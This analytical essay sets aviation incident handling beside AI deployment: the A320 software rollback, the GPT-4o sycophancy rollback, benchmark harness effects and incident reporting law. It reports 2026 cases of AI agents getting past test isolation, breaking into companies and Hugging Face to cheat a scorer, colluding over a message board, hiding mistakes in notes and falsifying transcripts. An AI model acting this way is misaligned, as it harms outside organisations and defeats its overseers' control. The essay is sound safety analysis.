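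One event with minor injuries is weak evidence for grounding half of the world's A320-family jets. If each of the 6,000 jets flies 3,000 hours a year, they fly 18 million hours a year in total. Suppose L104 caused one such pitch-down a year, and one in 50 was violent enough to break the aircraft. That would be one catastrophe in 900 million flight hours, slightly worse than the one in a billion that the FAA allows for a safety-critical system. Nobody knew either rate in November, but EASA could act without them because the remedy was so easy to apply. The FAA had no such remedy for the 737 MAX, whose flight-control software had contained its fault since the aircraft entered service.

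### The suspected bit flip

A high-energy particle that strikes a computer chip can change a stored 0 to a 1, or the reverse. Engineers call this a single event upset, or bit flip. *Single Event Upset*, from the Belgian solar physics center SIDC, reports that Airbus engineers arrived at this explanation by testing several scenarios on a simulator with real aircraft components and ruling out everything else.

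The particle was more likely a cosmic ray than the product of a solar storm, because SIDC points out that no burst of high-energy solar protons was in progress on October 30. A strong solar storm did arrive on November 11, when the affected aircraft were still flying with L104, and raised radiation at cruising altitude to nearly ten times its normal level. EASA describes only one pitch-down, but if the storm's peak lasted three hours, it added only slightly more than a day's worth of ordinary radiation, so the lack of a second event proves little.

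*Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* (Daniels, 2026) explains how new software could make old hardware vulnerable to radiation. Airliners don't use radiation-hardened chips, which are heavier and slower. They rely mainly on redundancy, in which several computers perform the same calculation and the others outvote one that has suffered a bit flip. Programmers can add a second layer of protection by storing critical values three times and restoring a corrupted copy from the other two. Daniels helped write the industry's standard for airborne software. His guess, as he calls it, is that L104 introduced a function that the other computer did not cross-check and that lacked enough protection of its own.

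A rough calculation supports his view that bit flips are common. SIDC cites an estimate of about 60 errors per hour per gigabyte of memory at the peak of the November storm. If the normal rate is a tenth of that, it is 6 per hour per gigabyte, or 6 per million hours per kilobyte. The 6,000 aircraft fly about 49,000 hours a day in total, so a given kilobyte of memory would have a bit flip on one of them about every three days. Memory chips differ a lot in their sensitivity, so the true rate could be very different. If the estimate is roughly right, L104 must have been vulnerable in only a few bits or at particular moments, such as a switchover, to have caused only one known event.

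On this account, the statistical pattern of the radiation stayed the same, but the software became less tolerant of it. L103+ would have tolerated the same bit flips, so its clean record would not have helped forecast how they would affect L104.

The official investigation has not confirmed the account. The NTSB's preliminary report, which AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025* dates to January 29, 2026, lists the design of the ELAC software as a possible contributing factor, based on Airbus' assessment. EASA's *Flight Controls* (2026), which replaced the emergency directive in July, still calls it only a "possible contributing factor". AirlineGeeks' *Passengers Sue JetBlue, Airbus Over Sudden Midair Descent* reports that three passengers have sued, alleging that JetBlue already knew of a recurring fault in the ELACs. If they are right, the switchover itself may be to blame,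 and returning to L103+ may not have removed the cause.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and it became sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the change to too much emphasis on short-term feedback. Its second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes the training and testing in more detail.

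OpenAI trains models like GPT-4o partly by reinforcement learning, in which several reward signals score the model's answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One of them was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI thinks that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

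OpenAI did not publish the weights of its reward signals, but invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose that an honest answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on user ratings, and a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If user ratings have weight w and the primary signal has weight 1 − w, training favors the honest answer as long as

0.8(1 − w) + 0.5w > 0.6(1 − w) + 0.9w, so w < 1/3

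Starting from w = 0, either of two different changes that raise w by 0.2 leaves the honest answer ahead. Together they raise w to 0.4 and training favors flattery, so testing each change alone would not have revealed the problem.

OpenAI tested the combined model with offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared questions. The results generally looked good, including those for behavior, but none of the tests that OpenAI required before a launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, giving the update to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users. Those who received the update seemed to like it.

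The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this fault because it counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of rating OpenAI had partly trained the model on. A model that had learned to please users at the expense of honesty would do well on the test. More users or a longer test would have measured approval more precisely without revealing the problem.

Several of OpenAI's expert testers, who spend time talking with each new model before release, said that the update's behavior felt slightly off, though none named sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update anyway because users had responded well to it, and later said that launching it was the wrong decision.

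OpenAI describes one case in which the testers were right, but a forecaster deciding how much weight to give their unease would also need to know how often they are uneasy about updates that turn out fine. Suppose that one update in ten is bad, and that testers feel uneasy about 80 percent of the bad ones and 30 percent of the good ones. An update that makes them uneasy then has about a 23 percent chance of being bad, up from 10 percent. That would justify delaying the release for a closer look, though perhaps not abandoning it.

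The release began on Thursday, April 24, and reached everyone on Friday. By Sunday OpenAI could see from user feedback and its own monitoring that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a user's message, to reduce the worst effects. On Monday it began returning everyone to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Some users had the update for about five days, and all had it for about three. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, so at one session per user per week, three days amount to more than 200 million sessions.

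### Finding the fault and going back

| | A320 software L104 | GPT-4o update of April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration record | Part number for each software version | Internal to OpenAI; no advance announcement |
| Time to detect | 29 days from the JetBlue event to the alert | About two days from full release |
| Who could order a reversal | EASA, the FAA and other regulators | OpenAI |
| Time to reverse | About three days for 98 percent of aircraft | About 24 hours |
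| Evidence about the old version | Earlier service; Airbus found it free of the suspected fault | Wide use until days before; no launch test for sycophancy |

Airlines could find the affected computers because each software version has a part number. Mechanics had to check it before the work and, if they loaded new software, again afterwards. But the part number alone was not enough to identify the aircraft at risk, because the same software could be acceptable in one aircraft and a reason to ground another. Airbus' alert covered the newer A320neo family, but it covered older aircraft only if they had upturned wingtips or used a function that reduces the load on the wings. Airbus revised the alert twice by the next day, partly to clarify which configurations it meant.

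Unlike OpenAI, users didn't know which version of GPT-4o was running. OpenAI had expected the change to be subtle, so it didn't announce it in advance, and its release notes contained little detail. It had already made five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness in about a year. Someone who tested GPT-4o in January could have correctly reached different conclusions from someone who tested it in late April.

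The difference in detection time mostly reflects how the two faults appeared. JetBlue's crew knew at once that something had happened, and investigators spent the 29 days finding out why, with flight recorders and the computers themselves to examine. GPT-4o's fault became visible only as a pattern across very many conversations, and OpenAI could reverse the update before it understood the cause. Users also recognized the flattery, whereas a model that had become slightly worse at reporting its own mistakes might have gone unnoticed for months.

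OpenAI reversed its update faster than the airlines did because it ran the model on its own servers and needed nobody's cooperation. But OpenAI, which had overruled its testers, also made the decision to reverse the update, whereas EASA could have grounded the A320 even if Airbus had disagreed.

Neither old version was completely safe. Airlines that returned to L103+ gave up the extra protection against loss of control that L104 was meant to add. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time before April, so it had reason to suspect that the previous version was also sycophantic, though less so. OpenAI could say that the old version was more balanced than the new one, which was enough to justify going back but doesn't show how often the old version failed.

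### One model on two harnesses

OpenAI's Sunday-night repair changed GPT-4o's behavior through new instructions, without any new training. New instructions, tools, memory or a different harness can also cause problems. OpenAI found cases where ChatGPT's memory of a user made sycophancy worse, although it had no evidence that this happened broadly. Two people using the same version on the same day could therefore face different risks.

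GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 in September 2026 show how much a harness can affect a model's score. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, tested the model on two harnesses and published both sets of scores the same day in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The Standard harness gives every developer's model the same minimal interface, and the model decides which notes to carry forward as it plays. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compacts long conversations. The best score was 62.7 percent on the Standard harness and 99.9 percent on the Provider Adapter harness.

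| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |

The two best scores come from different effort settings, but the gap is large at every setting. With no extended reasoning, Astra scored 34 points higher on the Provider Adapter than it did at maximum effort on the Standard harness. Effort had a large effect on one harness and almost none on the other, so whether more reasoning helps Astra depends on the harness.

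OpenAI had explained the likely mechanism in July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after each move. The model could see its past moves and brief notes, but it had to work out the game again every time. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. When OpenAI turned on retained reasoning and compaction instead, Sol's score on the public puzzles rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and the model used about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI has an interest in the higher figure, but it argues that its customers use these settings in ChatGPT and Codex.

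The effect of the harness changed a great deal between generations, so a forecaster who measured it on Sol would have underestimated it for Astra. The settings multiplied Sol's score by 2.9, but multiplying Astra's 62.7 percent by the same factor gives about 181 percent, which is impossible. Using odds, meaning the score divided by its distance from 100, avoids that problem. Sol's odds rose about fourfold, from 0.15 to 0.62. The same increase would raise Astra's odds from 1.68 to about 6.8, which corresponds to a score of 87 percent. Astra reached 98.6 percent at the same effort, 1.4 points short of a perfect score instead of the predicted 13. The comparison is rough, because the two tests used different puzzles and harnesses, and the score measures efficiency relative to humans rather than a probability of success.

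Journalists mixed up the two harnesses as well. In *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, TNW traces a widely repeated comparison of Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent and admits that it published the comparison too. Sol's figure came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7 percent, still a very large improvement.

A forecast attached only to a model's name is therefore incomplete. If a developer planned to restrict any model that scored above 90 percent on a test of dangerous skills, a gap like this one would decide whether the restriction applied. The forecast can also go out of date while the model stays the same, because someone may build a better harness a month after release. The same is true of measures of misbehavior; for example, OpenAI ran its scope test on Sol without the public version's safeguards.

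ARC Prize also tested Astra on a third harness, PRO-LONG, which let it write and run its own programs in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote separate programs to find routes, handle combat and predict patrols. ARC Prize observed no attempt to break out of the sandbox. The Standard harness gave Astra no sandbox, so even a long record of its behavior there could not have shown whether it would try to break out of one.

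For a model in public use, the overall failure rate is an average over configurations:

overall rate = (share of sessions in A × failure rate in A) + (share in B × failure rate in B) + …

Suppose a model fails once per million sessions in ordinary chat and 100 times per million as an agent. If 10 percent of sessions use it as an agent, the overall rate is 10.9 failures per million sessions. If that share rises to 30 percent, the overall rate almost triples, to 30.7, even though the model fails no more often in either setting. A forecaster who tracked only the overall rate would see a sudden deterioration and might look for the cause in the model instead of in how people use it.

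### Version control, re-testing and rollback

Version control is the aviation practice that transfers most easily. For each session, a developer can record the model version, instructions, tools, reasoning effort, whether memory was on and which safeguards applied, then count failures separately for each combination. The record will have gaps because customers build their own harnesses, and a developer sees the requests they send but not everything their software does with the answers. Airbus had an advantage because it could ask every airline to report within a week that it had done the work.

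Re-testing after every change is harder because there are so many configurations. A model with ten optional tools and six levels of effort has 6,144 (2¹⁰ × 6). To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in one configuration's failure rate from 1 to 2 percent, a tester needs about 2,300 sessions with each version. Covering every configuration of the new version would take about 14 million sessions. Detecting a rise from 1 to 2 in 10,000 takes about 235,000 sessions per configuration with each version. A developer therefore has to choose which configurations to test, and the obvious choices are those that people use most and those that could do the most damage. A machine-learning component frozen before approval, as in some proposals for aircraft, would need far less re-testing.

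The GPT-4o update shows that a large number of sessions doesn't help if nobody measures the right thing. OpenAI has since added sycophancy to its pre-launch tests and promised to treat behavioral faults as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. Both changes address the failure that had just occurred. OpenAI also planned an "alpha" stage in which volunteers try some updates early. They may find faults that a prepared test misses, but they are unlikely to resemble the people most at risk from a flattering model.

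Rollback limits the damage from problems that tests miss. It also reduces the evidence a developer needs before acting, as it did for EASA. If going back takes a day and causes little disruption, a developer can do it on a suspicion and investigate afterwards. The developer has to prepare before the release by keeping the old version ready to run, checking that it still works with current tools and deciding who may order a rollback. Even with full control of its servers, OpenAI took 24 hours because it wanted to avoid causing new faults during the switch.

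None of this works once a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that are needed to run it, because people can keep using their copies. The developer can release a corrected version and recommend it, but it has no list of who runs the old one, and no regulator can make them stop using it the way one can ground an aircraft.

Rollback also cannot undo harm that has already happened. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes a test of the withdrawn GPT-4o version in which someone pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations about being hungry, which ChatGPT wrote. Anyone who had made that request sincerely would still have had the answer after OpenAI restored the old model. Similarly, restoring an agent's previous version does not bring back a file it deleted or take back a password it sent to someone else.

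## Warnings before the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

A developer can't take back a leaked password, so it needs to notice the precursors of such a failure. Between July 11 and 13, 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. Models from Anthropic and Google had already broken into real companies during similar tests that spring, but neither developer knew it yet. Aviation has collected precursors for decades, and its experience helps us judge whether better reporting could have prevented the July attack.

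### How aviation collects precursors

On December 1, 1974, TWA flight 514 descended too early while approaching Washington's Dulles airport and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood what the controller's clearance allowed. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's pilots.

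The FAA and NASA responded in 1976 with the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots, controllers and mechanics send accounts of near misses and mistakes to NASA, which can't punish them and removes names before sharing a report. The FAA also agrees not to fine pilots or suspend their licenses over an inadvertent violation if they report it within ten days. This protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes.

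Airlines can also find warnings that nobody reports. In flight-data monitoring, an airline downloads recordings of its routine flights, and software flags any flight that exceeded a limit, for example by approaching the runway too fast. The NTSB investigates serious accidents. It is independent of the FAA, so it can criticize the FAA as well as the airline, but it can only recommend changes.

Reports help forecasters mainly by describing how something went wrong. A pilot can explain why a clearance was confusing, and others can then look for the same confusion at other airports. The number of reports is much less informative, because nobody knows what share of events people report. Suppose pilots make 1,000 altitude errors in a year and report a tenth of them. The next year, better training cuts the errors to 800, but a publicity campaign persuades pilots to report a fifth. Reports rise from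 100 to 160 while errors fall by 20 percent. Flight-data monitoring can give a true failure rate because it also records flights where nothing went wrong, but its software finds only the problems that someone has programmed it to look for.

### When the 2026 break-ins came to light

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes break-ins at three organizations by three Claude models. The break-ins happened in tests involving Irregular, a contractor that builds simulated networks for AI models to attack. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. The models mostly mistook the real systems they found for part of the exercise. In the most serious incident, Claude got into a database with several hundred rows of a company's production data. In another, it published malicious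 software online that ran on 15 real systems.

Sabin (2026) reports in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that Google's Gemini broke into three companies during another of Irregular's tests. Irregular confirmed to her that the causes were the same as in other developers' cases. Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* lists Meta among the developers whose models got into outside systems through Irregular's misconfigured tests.

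| Event | Occurred | Discovered | Disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude models break into three organizations (Anthropic) | From April | July 23–24 | July 30 |
| Agents in training exchange messages and reach the internet without permission (OpenAI) | May 12–26 | Around May 26 | August |
| An unreleased model uses a data service without permission, then invents figures (OpenAI) | May 15 | May 25 | September 16 |
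| Gemini breaks into three companies (Google) | May | Late July | September 18 |
| A model gets into outside systems (Meta) | Months before disclosure | By late July | By mid-September |
| Agents take control of an internal service (OpenAI) | June 26 | July 5, after an alert on June 27 | August |
| Agents break into Hugging Face (OpenAI) | July 11–13 | By July 16 (Hugging Face); July 20 (OpenAI) | July 16 (Hugging Face); July 21 (OpenAI) |
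| An unreleased model writes notes telling its next instance to ignore the developer (OpenAI) | July 18 | August 9 | September 16 |

The dates for the Hugging Face attack and the two incidents that led up to it come from OpenAI's technical report. Two others come from Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI*, a Romanian news report on cases that OpenAI published in September. Meta's dates are the least precise. The Indian Express's *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* reports only that Meta disclosed its case months later, and the discovery date is based on the assumption that Meta was among the developers that Irregular says it notified in late July.

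According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement and announced on July 16 that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. It didn't know whose agent it was. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged its role five days later.

Outsiders made other OpenAI cases public. In the spring, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki. Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach* recounts that OpenAI officials knew about the takeover, but the public learned of it from Reuters in September. OpenAI said the takeover was not a security incident and resembled behavior it had already reported. In May, its agents also broke into RubyGems, which distributes software packages to programmers. OpenAI acknowledged that intrusion only after others had reported it.

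OpenAI found the problems inside its own systems within about three weeks, while Anthropic and Google took roughly two to three months to learn what had happened in a contractor's tests. The true delays may be longer, because these dates come only from incidents that somebody eventually found.

Google knew about the break-ins in late July but said nothing publicly for about seven weeks. Gulf News' *Google Gemini breached three companies during cybersecurity test* reports that Google informed the three companies and federal authorities, but confirmed the break-ins to the public only after The Wall Street Journal asked. Google thought the break-ins didn't warrant disclosure because they had done no harm.

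### Counting the incidents

A count of these incidents by disclosure date would show almost nothing until mid-July and then many failures through September, although most of them happened between April and July. The later increase reflects OpenAI's disclosure on July 21, which prompted Anthropic to search its records. Databases can contain the same dating error. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry in an automated incident monitor, is dated September 1, although it places the break-ins between April and July.

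Other incident counts also lack a denominator. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has documented 44 incidents in which agents defied their users' intentions, left test environments or faked results. These incidents show that the July attack was not the only case of its kind, but not how often such cases occur. OpenAI warns that its six reports from September don't measure how frequent misalignment is.

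Anthropic's review comes closer to flight-data monitoring, because it covered every run in which Claude could have reached the internet. It found six affected runs among 141,006. Four of these used the same scenario and hit the same organization, so it is safer to count three independent incidents:

3 ÷ 141,006 ≈ 1 in 47,000 runs

If such incidents occur independently at a constant rate, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 1 in 228,000 to 1 in 16,000. The rate was far higher in AISI's 122-run test, but that test counted any unsanctioned action online. Anthropic's figure applies to tests with the same misconfiguration, which Irregular says it has fixed, so the figure isn't an estimate of how often Claude breaks into companies in ordinary use.

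Developers might want to pool their records because incidents are so rare. At 1 in 47,000, a developer with 10,000 such runs has a 19 percent chance of seeing at least one incident (1 − e^(−10,000/47,000)). If four such developers pool their records, the chance rises to 57 percent.

According to Mediafax, OpenAI also gave a rate for one of its six September cases, in which GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes wrote notes to itself to hide its mistakes. OpenAI found this behavior in 2.15 percent of the summaries it monitored during Sol's training and in 0.27 percent during GPT-6 Astra's. This eightfold fall is more useful to a forecaster than the number of reports alone, if OpenAI monitored both models in the same way.

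### What shared reports could have prevented

The best argument for sharing is that several developers had almost the same accident. In one of Anthropic's cases and in Google's, Irregular had given a fictional company the name of a real one, and the model targeted the real company over an internet connection that should not have existed. A warning from the first developer to find the problem could have spared the others. Irregular worked with all of them and was well placed to pass it on. But a source told Sabin that the developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on test procedures and safeguards.

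When only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed incidents, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler's *What Anthropic’s July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents* cautioned that two disclosures in nine days didn't establish an industry pattern. Google and Meta have since disclosed incidents too. Because their incidents share a contractor and a misconfiguration, they are strong evidence of a fault in the tests but weaker evidence of how other models would behave elsewhere.

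An incident also has to be discovered before it can be shared. United's pilots knew about their near miss six weeks before the TWA crash, but Anthropic and Google did not learn of their incidents until late July. On July 10, the day before the attack on Hugging Face, even a perfect reporting system would have contained none of the incidents in the table except OpenAI's own.

The developers lacked an equivalent of flight-data monitoring. Anthropic found suspicious transcripts on the day it began looking and had identified all three incidents by the next day. It concedes that real-time monitoring, or a more thorough review by either company, would have revealed the problem sooner. The two organizations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions, so the developers could not rely on victims to raise the alarm.

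However, reports from OpenAI could have helped the others. After OpenAI's disclosure on July 21, Anthropic took two days to start its review and four more to notify Irregular. If OpenAI had announced on May 26 that its agents were reaching the internet without permission, and Anthropic had reacted just as fast, Irregular would have heard about its misconfiguration on June 1, eight weeks earlier than it did. That would have been too late for Google, whose break-ins happened in May, but soon enough to prevent any of Anthropic's that happened after that date. This estimate is probably optimistic, because news of agents going online with no known victim would have caused less alarm than an attack on a well-known company.

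Fixing Irregular's tests would not have stopped the attack on Hugging Face. Irregular had left a connection open by mistake, whereas OpenAI's agents got around controls meant to isolate them in OpenAI's own test environment. But OpenAI's staff might have taken their own June 27 alert more seriously if they had just read that Claude had broken into three organizations.

### OpenAI's own warnings

OpenAI had two months of warnings before the attack. On May 12, an agent in training used an internal service to leave a note asking other agents for a missing file. Other agents found such notes and began to use the service as a message board. By May 26, agents had also used the service to reach the internet, which was forbidden. Around that time, one of OpenAI's teams noticed both the messages and the internet access.

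On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to agents in a cybersecurity test and found the message board, but the on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. The agents kept using the service so heavily that it failed on July 4. The next day, responders found that agents had taken control of it. OpenAI shut it down, rebuilt it with new restrictions and resumed the tests on July 7. Agents were back on the internet within about a day, and on July 11 they broke into Hugging Face.

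OpenAI admits that some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response. Its incident response leaders did not understand the significance of the agents' messages in early July, although another team had seen similar ones in May. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA's head of aviation safety was likewise unfamiliar with the details of his agency's forecast. Both organizations already had the relevant information, so an outside reporting system would have helped only if it had sent that information back to someone with the authority and willingness to act.

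The signals that mattered are easy to pick out in hindsight. OpenAI's engineers presumably saw many other oddities that spring that led to nothing, and stopping a test for each one would have been disruptive. But by July 5 they knew that agents had taken over a service inside the company, which is harder to dismiss as just another oddity.

The earlier incidents may also have helped cause the attack. The message board and the unintended internet access were available while OpenAI trained the unreleased research model that did most of the damage. Mediafax reports that agents in training had used one another's notes to improve their answers. If training rewarded those answers, it would have made the model more likely to look for other agents again. Aviation has no close equivalent, since the United crew's near miss did not make the next airliner more likely to descend early.

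OpenAI has since expanded its automatic monitoring of models' reasoning and actions. It claims that the new system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That test covers a single known event and doesn't show how many false alarms the system would raise. Under a new rule, responders are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. This rule may make more difference than the monitoring, since the test in June continued because nobody saw a need to stop it.

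### Seven hundred agents

The other objection to the value of precursors is that the July attack may have been too different from anything before it. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that roughly 1,200 agents used the message board between July 8 and July 13, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. They exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test's automatic scoring worked so that they could cheat.

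One of the three investigators later wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that the attack had surprised her, and she called it a major warning shot. This is some evidence that people who follow the field closely would not have predicted the attack from earlier incidents.

The separate elements of the attack had appeared before, though. OpenAI's agents had already exchanged messages and reached the internet without permission in May. On May 26, agents in an unrelated training run had used other people's Hugging Face accounts, although OpenAI has no evidence of a link to the July attack. A forecaster who knew this could reasonably have expected more messages, more unauthorized internet use and perhaps more incidents at Hugging Face, but would have had little evidence that hundreds of agents would divide up the work.

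The number of agents that took part depended on how they affected one another. Once the break-in was under way, more than 90 percent of the 533 agents active on the board quickly joined in. Hundreds of agents could copy one agent's discovery from the shared board, so a large test could end in an attack even if a small one had passed without incident. If each agent had decided independently, a test with ten agents would have given a fair idea of what a thousand would do. Because the agents influenced one another, the 700 agents count as one failure rather than 700 in an estimate of the failure rate.

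Only part of this history has been independently reviewed. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment. OpenAI gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. It could remove non-public information from their report, but they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. Their review did not cover the incidents in training or OpenAI's own investigation, so the account of the warnings in May relies mainly on OpenAI's report.

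A reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, republished on the forum LessWrong, objected to these terms and asked for the access and editorial independence that the NTSB has. METR also wants outside experts to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents. According to The Decoder, it wants those experts to be able to run the models involved and analyze their training data. That access would let investigators test whether the message board in May had taught the research model to look for another one.

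### The AI Incident Database

*Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (McGregor, 2020) introduced the AI Incident Database, a public collection that started with more than 1,000 reports from newspapers, trade publications and academic papers. McGregor modeled it partly on the NTSB's database, which people can search by full text or by categories such as location, aircraft and phase of flight. He also followed a catalog of computer security flaws in giving each incident a permanent number, so that people can refer to the same event. Incident 3 covers the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes and has 18 reports, which differ on how much to blame the technology or the people.

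McGregor hoped that product managers and engineers would search the database before building something. For instance, someone planning a video service for children could learn that YouTube Kids had recommended inappropriate videos, and design theirs to avoid this. Aviation uses narrative reports in the same way, and this use doesn't require a failure rate. He also hoped that researchers could track changes in the rate of incidents, for example in policing. That is more doubtful, because the database does not record how much the police use AI, and the number of press reports depends on what journalists find interesting.

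In McGregor's account, AI incidents differ from aviation accidents, which share a well-defined context, because people can apply AI to anything. An AI incident database therefore has to accept kinds of failure that its designers did not foresee, so he let different groups add their own categories instead of imposing a single scheme.

A second difference, which matters more for finding precursors, is what counts as an incident. McGregor cites aviation's distinction between an accident, which causes death or substantial damage, and an incident, which only raises the risk of an accident. His database collects cases in which AI has caused real problems, so many of its "incidents" would be closer to accidents in aviation's terms. The database also depends on public sources. Before July, nobody had published anything about the break-ins by Claude and Gemini, so no search of the database would have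 found them.

### Reports and liability

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) looks to aviation safety reporting and other monitoring schemes for lessons on governing AI models in use. One possible lesson is to separate incident reports from liability. A developer that admits a break-in gives the victim evidence for a lawsuit and may give the police evidence of a crime. Hugging Face had already gone to law enforcement when OpenAI realized that its agents were responsible. OpenAI came forward within a day, but a company with a less conspicuous victim might keep quiet. It would have less reason to keep quiet if its report could not be used against it.

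Aviation's protection for people who report violations is narrower than this argument requires, because it covers only individuals' inadvertent violations and excludes accidents and crimes. A rule modeled on it would protect a developer that reported agents exchanging forbidden messages, but probably not one whose agents had broken into another company. Victims also need to know about break-ins, since two of the organizations that Claude entered did not know that anyone had been inside their systems. A workable rule could keep the report itself out of court, leave the underlying logs available as evidence, and require the developer to notify victims.

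Anonymity would be harder to copy in AI. NASA can conceal a pilot's identity by removing the name from a report, because there are hundreds of thousands of pilots. Only a handful of companies develop the most capable models, so a report of what happened in a particular test could identify its source even without a name.

### Reporting duties at the end of 2026

The main legal duty in the United States comes from California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026. It requires developers of the most powerful models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Most of the law's definition covers harm that has already happened, such as a loss of control that kills or injures someone. One part covers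 near misses in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. This part also applies inside the company, except in tests designed to provoke the deception. Large developers must also regularly send summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use to the state.

The attack on Hugging Face did not kill or injure anyone, so the deception clause is the most likely to apply. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts they examined. But in the cases they saw, the agents meant to fool an automatic scorer rather than OpenAI's staff, and it is unclear whether that counts as deceiving the developer.

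The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. An incident counts as serious only if it leads to actual harm, for example to someone's health, property or critical infrastructure, so developers don't have to report near misses. The voluntary code of practice adds deadlines, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. It is less clear whether the Act covers unreleased models. Ansari cites research by Pistillo that finds the Act applies to AI systems used only inside a company, with narrow exceptions, but considers the practical side of those duties undeveloped.

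Voluntary channels cover more kinds of events. In September, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* described how the company would disclose unexpected behavior, including behavior in training and internal tests that falls short of a security breach. Staff report cases to senior safety and alignment leaders, who decide whether to investigate further. The framework is meant to let OpenAI publish before it has found the cause or a remedy. OpenAI said at the time that there was no industry-wide standard, and it was still working on a way to report such incidents to the US government.

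| Channel | Obligation | Near misses | Internal tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's law | Mandatory | Only some cases of deception | Yes, with an exception for tests designed to provoke deception |
| EU AI Act | Mandatory | No | Unclear for unreleased models |
| OpenAI's framework | Voluntary | Yes | Yes |
| AI Incident Database | Voluntary | Only if already public | Only if already public |

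Google's break-ins in May would probably fall outside both laws, because Google says they harmed nobody. Irregular had the clearest view of the shared fault, but it is a contractor, and both laws place their reporting duties on the developers of the models.

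## Approving machine learning in aircraft, and approving AI models as if they were aircraft

The reporting duties in California and the EU mostly apply after something has gone wrong. An airliner needs a type certificate before it carries passengers, and in June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a comparable check for the most capable AI models. Aviation regulators have been working on the smaller problem of how to approve machine learning inside an aircraft. They are starting with models that do narrow tasks, so their method is hard to extend to general-purpose models.

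### Rules for machine learning in aircraft

Engineers who write conventional flight software start from written requirements and can trace each piece of code back to one of them. In machine learning, they give a computer examples, and it adjusts a model's internal numbers until the outputs fit them. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by the joint committee of the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE, explains that this is a problem for certification because people cannot directly understand the resulting design or trace its details to what the aircraft needs.

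The committee is writing a standard for such systems. Its draft deals with the problem largely by limiting which models qualify:

- Engineers must finish training before the model enters service, using examples with known correct answers. The model then stays frozen, so it cannot learn from what it meets in flight.
- The model and the data processing it needs form one bounded component. Existing standards still govern the rest of the aircraft.
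- Engineers must still assess how serious each failure would be. Aviation has five levels of assurance for software, from E, where a failure has no effect on safety, to A, where it could destroy the aircraft. The draft goes no higher than C, which covers failures that might injure people or overload the crew but would not normally kill anyone.

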